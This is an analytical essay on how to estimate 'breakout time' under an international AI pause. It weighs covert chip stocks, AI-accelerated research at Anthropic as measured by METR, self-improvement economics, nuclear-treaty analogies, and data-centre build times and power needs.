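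### A more efficient way to learn

The most serious objection is that a new learning method might need far fewer chips. The estimates above mostly assume that AI will keep improving roughly as it has so far, through large training runs and many experiments. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks progress toward human-level AI instead depends on people who work with small models and publish their findings. Once they discover the right approach, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence.

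The human brain is some evidence that such a method could exist. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* notes that if a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, a single H100 roughly matches it. The supplement's median project could then run more than a million artificial minds at once. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write the program, so this is no evidence of when anyone will find the method. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that a few hundred thousand chips could never be enough.

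A common reply is that most efficiency gains depend on scale. One contributor to the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement puts the share at about 90%. An improvement depends on scale if it saves a lot of computing in a large training run and little in a small one, so a project with few chips gains little from it. This is compatible with MIRI's finding that researchers test most new ideas with little computing, because an idea that takes little computing to discover may still be much more useful to someone with a large data centre.

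The reply works well against the fear that a small laboratory or a criminal group will build superintelligence. It works less well for a government with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could do training runs as large as those of 2025 and would get most of the gains that appear at that size. The reply also describes improvements to existing methods, and a fundamentally different method may not follow the same pattern.

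Plan A has a further weakness here, because it requires the leading projects to publish their research. A covert project could read about most new algorithms instead of having to discover them. Plan A predicts that this openness would reduce the incentive to look for better algorithms, since a company could not keep its discoveries to itself, and it calls for regulators to steer companies towards adding chips instead. According to a participant in the same discussion, one of the authors has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators. Another participant doubts that governments could slow that progress by more than a factor of two.

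In reply to critics, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the open projects could reach it in a few months with the rest. He concludes that anyone who fears small covert projects should be even more afraid of the present race. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement, but it doesn't show that breakout would be any slower. If a much more efficient method exists, the covert project still needs only two years, and an agreement has to be designed with that in mind.

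Alexander accepts that the estimate will not hold forever, because chips and algorithms improve. A system that needs a city-sized data centre today might eventually need only the equipment of a university department. At that point no government could trust another's compliance, because anyone could be hiding enough computers. He expects this within a few decades and concludes that the parties should finish what they want to do under the agreement before then.

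### Hidden chips when the others multiply or disappear

A covert project's chips are worth less to it as everyone else gets more. In Plan A, the number of chips in open data centres keeps growing. If the world's stock doubled every year from 200 million, a hidden stock of 500,000 would fall from 0.25% of the total to less than 0.01% in five years. The open projects would continue to develop better AI than the covert one, so the cheating government would gain little even if its own AI steadily improved.

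Some critics would rather destroy the chip industry. One of them, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, suggests that the United States and China scrap a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The critic thinks that if the agreement later collapsed, a government racing at full speed would still need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI, which would make open breakout very slow.

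But dismantling chips would also make any hidden chips more important. One of Plan A's authors replied with the example of a covert project that keeps 100,000 chips. By 2040 its researchers have made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient, and they are a few years from automating AI research. They would be far behind the open projects under Plan A, but ahead of everyone in a world that had dismantled its chips. The breakout time might be the same in both worlds, or even longer in the second, where there would be less published research to copy. But the breakout would give the cheating government the most powerful AI in the world only in the second. The author was unsure which plan was better overall.

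The critic answered that a powerful AI would have much less to work with in a world without large data centres or a robot industry, and that other governments would notice if it began building them. In Plan A, by contrast, a government that secretly built a smarter AI might quickly gain an advantage by seizing some of the enormous computing capacity around it.

Plan A's growing stock of chips makes covert breakout unattractive, but it also makes open breakout faster. Tom Davidson, another critic, compares the extra chips to dry tinder, and Kokotajlo concedes the point. In his example, companies that are one year from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029 might be only a month away if it collapsed in 2033, because they would have so many more chips. To guard against this, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down.

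MIRI's agreement would leave existing chips in use under monitoring, but it resembles the dismantled world more than it does Plan A, because the open frontier would stand still. A covert project would only have to pass a fixed level, and nobody would know how far a project with a given number of chips could have got. Some readers suggested that an international authority run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as it thought a covert project might have. Its progress would be the closest thing to a measurement of breakout time. But the project would require the authority to do the research that the agreement was meant to stop, and MIRI has not decided whether that would be wise.

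## The view that existing models and AI-assisted research make breakout fast

A state that openly leaves a halt with its data centres, researchers and latest models already has most of what it needs, whereas a covert project with few chips may need more than a decade. The state has no site to build, and its models can help with the remaining research. In an earlier example, a state spent two years on research and 145 days on training, about 29 months in all. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research, the same state would finish training after about 17 months. The case for a fast breakout depends on whether AI speeds up research that much and whether the speedup grows as models improve.

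### Why the last stretch could be the shortest

The September 2026 proposal for a pause modelled on the Iran deal notes that researchers already use current models to improve training and test new ideas faster than they could alone. It argues that every new model, including those a company uses only internally, speeds up work on its successor, so getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than getting from 60% to 80%.

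If this is right, governments need to judge a permitted model by how quickly a state could get from it to a dangerous one, as well as by what it can do. A model 80% of the way to dangerous capability may be harmless in itself but leave a cheating state close enough to finish before anyone noticed. The table compares two ways of covering the same distance in 33 months. In one, the pace is steady. In the other, each fifth of the distance takes 30% less time than the fifth before it, a figure invented for the example.

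| Level the agreement permits | Time left at a steady pace | Time left at a rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the way | 26 months | 21 months |
| 40% | 20 months | 13 months |
| 60% | 13 months | 7 months |
| 80% | 7 months | 3 months |

An agreement aiming for a one-year breakout time could permit a model 60% of the way to dangerous capability at the steady pace, but only 40% at the rising pace. The pace rises more sharply in Gan's calibration, where the second half of the way takes only about three of the 18 months.

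The author contrasts AI with uranium, where every pound takes the same work and having half the material for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. This is true of quantity but not of enrichment, since uranium at 3.67% has already had most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The negotiators of 2015 therefore faced much the same problem, because the level they permitted was harmless in itself but close to a dangerous one.

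An AI model can help make the next one, whereas having enriched uranium doesn't make a centrifuge spin faster. Nuclear analysts can calculate breakout time by dividing the remaining work by a known rate, but analysts of AI would have to estimate how the rate will change.

The argument also leaves out the possibility that later steps are harder. If each fifth of the way took twice as much research as the one before, but better models made researchers only 50% faster each time, the last fifth would take the longest.

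### A pause defined by breakout time

The September proposal starts with a breakout time and derives its limits from that, whereas most plans for a pause start with a limit, such as a freeze at the current frontier or a cap on chips. Under the proposal, a skilled and well-funded team starting from the best permitted model should need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous one. The author counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack.

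The author wants to be confident of at least one year of actual breakout time, because governments and international bodies react slowly. The author would tolerate a three-year estimate that turned out to be one year, but not a one-year estimate that turned out to be four months. Both examples assume that the estimate is three times the true figure. With that error, a two-year target would leave only eight months, so the author's reasoning supports three years rather than two.

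Even a two-year breakout time would be hard to achieve. The author believes the world is only one to two years from fully self-improving AI at the current pace, so a freeze at today's frontier would immediately miss the target unless it also slowed anyone who tried to race. Governments could permit fewer chips, weaker models or some combination of the two, much as the JCPOA's negotiators could allow more centrifuges in exchange for less stockpiled uranium. The author suggests that allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

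Gan's rule, that four times the computing doubles the pace of research, gives a rough idea of what this exchange requires. Doubling the chips would make research about 1.4 times as fast, so the distance from Fable 5.0 to the endpoint would have to be 1.4 times the distance from GPT-6. If a state with GPT-6 needed two years, Fable 5.0 would have to be about ten months further from the endpoint. Nobody has measured either distance, and the author offers the exchange only as an illustration. By the same rule, chip limits alone would have to cut a racing state's research computing to a quarter to stretch 18 months of research to three years.

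The author is inclined to delete the weights of at least GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion would set back the companies that built them and any rival that relied on distillation. But it could not set anyone back further than the strongest open-weight model, because anyone may already have a copy. The author puts the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the frontier, so deletion would undo roughly that much progress. Researchers would also lose the strongest models' help, but they would remember how they built those models. Most of a three-year breakout time would have to come from limits on chips and research.

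This floor is more of a problem for the biological endpoint. If a skilled team could turn the best open-weight model into a dangerous biological assistant within a year, no amount of deletion would restore a two-year breakout time for that endpoint. The proposal would be more workable if its target applied only to self-improving AI and governments dealt with biological weapons separately.

The limits would also have to change over time. The author expects some people to continue banned research on algorithms and the results to leak. In the proposal's example, the best permitted system is Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and the best open-weight system is Model 5. If someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient, the authority in charge should consider ordering Model 8 deleted and making Model 7 the new limit. If someone instead releases an open-weight model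 above the limit, the authority should reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

A limit that can be lowered is better than a fixed one, but there is a point below which it cannot go. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or rises 20% every two months. If a ban suppressed nine tenths of this progress, a 20% gain would still arrive every 20 months. If the steps between models are equal, three such gains would bring the limit down to Model 5 within five years. After that, the authority could respond to leaks only by taking away chips.

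### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an index of how much AI contributes to its research and development (R&D). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "led" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

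Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

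A bigger limitation for breakout time is that the index measures AI's share of the work, which is weak evidence of speed. The next model may not arrive much sooner if people still need as long to do their own part and check Claude's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They measured progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,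 Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI. The acceleration is much stronger evidence for a fast breakout than the index, because it concerns how quickly better models arrive. It also surprised people who follow the field closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

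The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Other governments could make the same mistake about a state whose best models are secret, and so overestimate its breakout time.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. Those using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. There are good reasons to distrust such numbers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

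But even if the employees were right, the company as a whole might not move 12 times as fast, because speeding up one part of a process doesn't shorten the other parts (Amdahl's law). If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole would be about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the whole would be only about 2.2 times as fast. To go much faster, the company would need AI to take over the remaining kinds of work, and the rapid rise in Anthropic's index suggests that this is starting to happen.

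METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves on some points. Their estimate concerns well-specified tasks at a single company, and skill at such tasks may improve faster than the judgement needed to choose a promising line of research.

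Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, some of the acceleration comes from methods that a company or state could keep through a halt, even if it deleted its latest models.

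METR published a second document the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

The September proposal predicts that research will keep accelerating as the models improve, which is a stronger claim than a one-time doubling in speed. Cunningham and eight other economists ask when this would happen without additional researchers or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their question is relevant to a covert breakout because a covert project has few ways to add either.

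In their model, progress keeps accelerating if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so the ECI rises by 6.5 points whenever efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. The remaining term, the response of research productivity to capability, must then be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make research at least about 15% more productive.

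The actual gain seems to be smaller. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity, after the company's models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. That is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

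If a covert project doubles its algorithmic efficiency, its models gain about 4.5 points. At 9% a point, that raises research effort by nearly half. But in this calibration, effort would have to double to keep up the pace, because improvements become harder to find. If progress is proportional to effort, the next doubling of efficiency takes about a third longer than the last. On these figures, a project with fixed staff and chips would progress most slowly over the last fifth of the way, the opposite of what the September proposal predicts. The leading companies avoid this slowdown by adding people and chips every year.

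But the calibration is too rough to settle the matter. One of the estimates that the economists cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year rather than threefold. Using it would cut the requirement from 15% a point to about 7%, and the 9% would then be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the return to research and raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

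The November figures are evidence of stronger feedback. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model, the gain would exceed 15% per point as long as the newer model scored less than about five points higher. Self-reported productivity is a poor measure of research effort, so this is far from proof that the threshold has been crossed. But it makes the earlier 9% figure a weak basis for assuming that breakout will stay slow.

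Acceleration could also come in spurts. AI may be most useful for improvements that are easy to check, such as making code use chips more efficiently. If the code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress depends on parts of the research where AI helps less. Some better algorithms improve results only in large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe in an appendix, further improvements in algorithms add nothing until computing power grows to match. A covert project would reach this limit much sooner than an open one.

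But a state close to the endpoint doesn't need the acceleration to last. If it halted when automating AI research was one year away at the old pace, it could finish in about six months at the pace METR measured, provided it kept the models and computing that made that pace possible. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time on its most-used internal platform. A covert project would have to run its agents on the same hidden chips it needed for experiments and training, so even with a copy of the best model it would probably gain much less.

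## The view that no usable figure can be given

A covert project with few chips might need more than a decade to break out, while a state that leaves a halt when AI is already close to dangerous capability might need six months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the two cases. Much of the rest comes from guesses about how much computing and research a dangerous system requires, so a sceptic can fairly question whether such a figure is useful.

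*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, is the most direct criticism of the nuclear comparison. Michael Horowitz is at the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn is at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They do not discuss breakout time, but most of their objections to governing AI like nuclear weapons also apply to that measure. They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, that it has no input governments can control as they control enriched uranium, and that its strategic value grows gradually.

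Many scholars share these doubts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and found much the same differences. But Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the failure is instructive. On this view, looking for AI's equivalent of 25 kg of uranium-235 is worthwhile even if there isn't one, because negotiators would learn what they have to settle by agreement.

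### Nobody knows how much computing is enough

No theory predicts what a model will be able to do from the size of its training run in the way that physics predicts roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and developers often find out only after training it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments therefore use training compute as a stand-in for capabilities they cannot yet observe. By his account, 10^26 FLOP had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny by 2024. That is a hundred times MIRI's proposed cap, and neither number is meant to estimate where danger begins.

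Breakout time depends on how much compute the dangerous training run needs, and the possible range is enormous. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2×10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another 10,000-fold jump is possible by 2030. A state with 500,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could finish a run the size of GPT-4's in 28 hours, but would need 32 years for one 10,000 times larger. An analyst who knew only that the dangerous run lay somewhere between those sizes could not give a useful estimate of breakout time.

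Testing finished models does not settle the matter either. Anthropic's safety policy tied stricter safeguards to predefined capability levels. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that these levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. If a company with full access to its own model cannot tell whether the model has reached a given capability level, a foreign government is unlikely to do better.

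The best reply is that governments can agree on an endpoint without knowing where danger begins. The IAEA's significant quantity is such a convention, since the agency applies the same 25 kg to every state, however skilled its weapon designers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, also presents its numerical thresholds as best guesses that need more study.

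Governments could adapt the IAEA's test and measure breakout time up to the point when evaluators can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous. By that standard, models may already have reached the biological endpoint. Its breakout time would then be zero, as Iran's was by one count once it held enough uranium enriched to 60%. For automated AI research, the test would set an earlier endpoint than requiring proof of danger.

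This reply is only partly successful, because a convention about training compute could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Physics limits how small a bomb's core can be, so a convention about uranium cannot be wildly wrong. If governments agreed on 10^27 FLOP as the endpoint, they could calculate a breakout time, but a dangerous system might need more or less compute than that.

### A tenfold uncertainty, worked through

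Suppose analysts had somehow narrowed the compute needed for the dangerous training run to between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. The table gives the training time for three stocks of chips running at 40% utilisation.

| Chips available | If the run needs 10^27 FLOP | If the run needs 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100s | 58 days | 19 months |
| 250,000 H100s | 116 days | 38 months |
| 79,000 H100s | 12 months | 10 years |

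If the other stages took a year in total, a state with 500,000 H100s would have a breakout time of 14 to 31 months. Another government could not tell from this range whether it had two years to respond.

But it could still choose a limit on chips. If it wanted training alone to take at least a year, a cap of 79,000 H100s would achieve this even at the bottom of the range, though the cap might be ten times stricter than necessary. *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal, similarly allows for wide errors by aiming for three years to be confident of one.

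The decision depends almost entirely on the low end of the range. If 10^26 FLOP were enough, the state with 79,000 chips would finish training in about five weeks. Analysts who want to help governments should therefore focus more on how little computing might be enough than on the most likely amount.

### Strategic value that rises by degrees

Even a crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, so it makes sense to ask when a state will have one. Horowitz and Kahn call the value of nuclear weapons binary. They think AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, where the advantage depends on how well the technology performs. In discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts expected the risks from advanced AI to emerge as systems reason better, act more independently and contribute more to research. They broadly agreed that these risks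 do not depend on a single technological milestone.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will be able to identify artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, only in retrospect. The Manhattan Project had clearly succeeded when the bomb exploded, and the effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither a clear arrival nor immediate effects. A definition based on economic impact describes the state of the world more than the model, and developers can build systems that score well on tests without being much use in practice. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, *Towards mutually assured cooperation* treats AI as a potentially decisive weapon, but it also predicts that states will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight.

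*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains widely differing timelines for advanced AI. Miles Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that AGI could arrive within five to ten years, and Sarah Kreps assumes 15 to 30. The timelines differ partly because the contributors define the goal differently, and a breakout time measured to "AGI" would be subject to the same disagreement.

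Yet both sets of critics allow an exception. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems in case they are. The exception covers AI that automates AI research, the endpoint that matters most for breakout. It deserves more weight now than the critics gave it, because they wrote in mid-2025, before METR measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

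Even where value rises gradually, analysts can estimate the time to several levels of capability and ask which policies would lengthen those times. A policy that lengthens all of them helps whichever level turns out to matter. Halving a state's chips doubles its training time for a run of any size, although this would do little to delay a capability that the state could reach by lightly retraining a model it already has.

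Some policies are harder to rank. Suppose governments could either halve the 500,000 H100s in the table or restrict research enough to delay a breakout by six months. Halving the chips would add only 58 days if the dangerous run needs 10^27 FLOP, but 19 months if it needs 10^28. The two policies add the same delay at about 3×10^27 FLOP, so restricting research is better below that figure and halving the chips is better above it. Calculating breakout time can't settle the choice while the compute requirement is unknown, but it does show that the choice depends on that requirement.

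### Knowledge and weights can be copied

A state has to enrich another 25 kg of uranium-235 for a second bomb, whereas a company that has trained a model can copy it for almost nothing. Horowitz and Kahn regard this difference as crucial because governments can restrict access to a scarce mineral but cannot easily stop information from spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can keep secrets among the hundreds of thousands of AI technologists in private companies. They estimate that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind the American leaders in 2025.

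Chips are harder to copy, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can control them well enough. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China and expect Chinese firms to be able to match the leading suppliers eventually. They also argue that if open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, states have less reason to accumulate controlled chips.

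Breakout time for AI is unstable because models can be copied. Iran's nuclear breakout time fell from a year to a week over about three years, and its government announced many of the steps. A stolen or published model could shorten another state's breakout time by as much in a day, perhaps without anyone else noticing.

However, Soviet spies also stole nuclear secrets from the Manhattan Project. According to a historical study that Hatz cites, AI secrets are likely to leak at a similar rate, even under wartime security. Nuclear breakout time remained useful after the knowledge spread because it measures the time needed to produce fissile material, which was still difficult to make. An AI version can work the same way if at least one necessary input stays scarce.

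Belfield thinks advanced chips are scarce enough to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, controls goods that each have between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. According to *AI breakout time*, ASML makes about 60 of its most advanced lithography machines a year and sells them for $200 million to $400 million each, so a government could trace them more easily than centrifuge parts. Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that this concentration is temporary, but it needs to last only as long as an agreement does. Belfield says his own proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms became far more efficient, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

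Analysts can account for leaks by calculating breakout time twice, once for a state using its own models and once for the same state with a copy of the best model in the world. The difference is how much time good security adds. If the second result is unacceptably short, a cap on chips will not be enough unless governments also protect or delete the models' weights.

### False confidence and political dispute

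Horowitz and Kahn warn that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations of how well the world can control the spread of AI. A breakout time in months could easily inflate them too, because it looks like a measurement. Officials who heard "three years" might delay preparations they would have made if they had heard "we don't know". A wide range has the opposite problem, since governments that prefer to do nothing can always quote the top of it. Anthropic found that uncertainty about its own models weakened its case for action by the rest of the industry.

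A low figure could be even more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If they fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, they may attack first. A published breakout time of six months could encourage that fear even if the true figure were six years.

Governments would also find it hard to agree on the inputs. Vaynman and Volpe point out that nuclear plants are fairly isolated, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about a country's other forces. AI is used throughout both the economy and the military, and the access needed to verify limits on it could expose secrets in both. Without that access, each side could choose assumptions that suited its own position.

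The Iran negotiations suggest that governments can reach a deal without agreeing on a breakout time. American and Iranian officials used different outputs for the same centrifuge, so they calculated different breakout times. The deal limited centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors could count, and neither government had to accept the other's estimate. An AI agreement could likewise cap chips and training runs while each government privately decided whether the caps gave it enough time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* suggests leaving technical details out of the main text, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did by leaving the specifics of inspections to each country and the IAEA.

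Disputes would be much harder to avoid under the September proposal, under which an authority would tighten the limits whenever breakout time became too short. A company that had to delete its best model would challenge the estimate behind the order.

Giving no figure has its own dangers. Kreps argues that states miscalculate mainly because they are uncertain about their rivals' capabilities, intentions and thresholds. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* warns that uncertain thresholds increase the pressure to strike first. Kreps concludes that rapid and fairly transparent development might be safer than a slow race, though Brundage's chapter gives good reason to doubt this. But her point about uncertainty also applies to a halt. Governments will estimate each other's breakout times whether or not anyone publishes a figure, and a frightened government will probably assume the shortest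 one. If analysts publish a range along with the endpoint, number of chips and size of run they assumed, other governments can at least check the arithmetic and dispute the assumptions.

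## Which input changes the estimate most

A breakout needs five inputs: chips, a site with electricity, researchers, weights and methods. Which input changes the estimate most depends on what the state already has. If it has kept large data centres, training is quick and research takes up most of the time. If it has few chips, the shortage affects the estimate more than almost anything else, unless the state obtains weights that already have the dangerous capability.

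### Chips

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time if the developer can keep them equally busy. Extra chips also speed up experiments in the research stage, though probably by less, and let the developer run more copies of the finished model.

The 145-day example assumed 100,000 H100s, and the largest sites now have many more. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. It puts the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The table compares the five largest sites with a Chinese one described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column gives the calculated time each site would need for the same run of 5×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

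| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 10 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 14 days |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 18 days |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 MW | 19 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | 19 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 179 days |

These figures are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The 6 November ranking still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. Owners can also divide a site among many jobs. But a state with any of the five American sites could repeat Grok 4's training within about a month, even if the site's power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4. A run ten times as large would take about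 98 days on Colossus 2.

A state without chips has to buy or make them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to produce 880,000. At those rates, Nvidia makes 100,000 in under two days and Huawei in about six weeks. If China openly withdrew from a halt with its chip factories intact, they could therefore make enough chips to fill the data centre in the example before builders finished it.

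Some of Huawei's production uses foreign memory chips from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. At 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would need about five months to make 100,000 H100-equivalents. Imports could quickly make up the shortfall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s, a later Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Most other countries have no chipmaker like Huawei, so the time they need to get chips depends almost entirely on whether someone will sell them any.

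### Sites and electricity

Building a site delays a breakout only if it takes longer than the research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure comes from the developer's plan for Colossus 2.

The plan was slightly too optimistic, judging by the dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Workers began clearing land on 28 February 2025. The site had 490 MW for computing by 6 April 2026 and 946 MW by 15 June. Cooling and other overheads add up to about 40%, so total power must have passed a gigawatt between those April and June dates, 13 to 15 and a half months after clearing began.

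A state in a hurry would start training before it had the full gigawatt. Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents running by 19 October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began. Those chips could do the example run in 52 days, so training would end a little over nine months after the start of land clearing. A state that waited until June 2026 for 1.1 million chips would train in 13 days but finish more than six months later. For a run of this size, the relevant figure is the time to the first few hundred thousand chips, and estimates that use the time to a gigawatt overstate breakout time.

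The record build time for a completed frontier site is even shorter. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims 122 days for the original Colossus, which the company set up in an existing factory building, and 92 more to double it to 200,000 chips. The company had been told to expect 24 months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the 122 days as a reported figure and projects around two years for OpenAI's Abilene site.

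Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, went up much more slowly than xAI's. Land clearing began in October 2023, the first building began operating in June 2025, and the site did not reach 81,000 H100-equivalents until August 2026. This is a good reason not to assume that every government could match xAI. Horinger is a poor guide to what China could do in a race, though, because its builders may not have been in a hurry and a shortage of chips may have held them back.

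Electricity is rarely the obstacle for a single project. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, 100,000 H100s need 140 megawatts, a small load for most national grids. Electricity becomes a serious constraint for a programme on the scale of the whole American AI industry, which Epoch AI expects to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of generating capacity in the United States, 2.5% in China, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom.

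China can also tolerate less efficient chips. Based on the table's figures, Horinger uses two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing.

The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that the record sites do about 40% more computing per watt each year. A state that cannot buy the latest chips misses this gain and needs a larger site for the same training run.

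Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each further increase in compute will take longer to prepare, because companies that once rented a few machines now have to build sites and expand chip factories. This would slow a state trying to exceed the largest existing training runs more than one repeating a run from two years ago.

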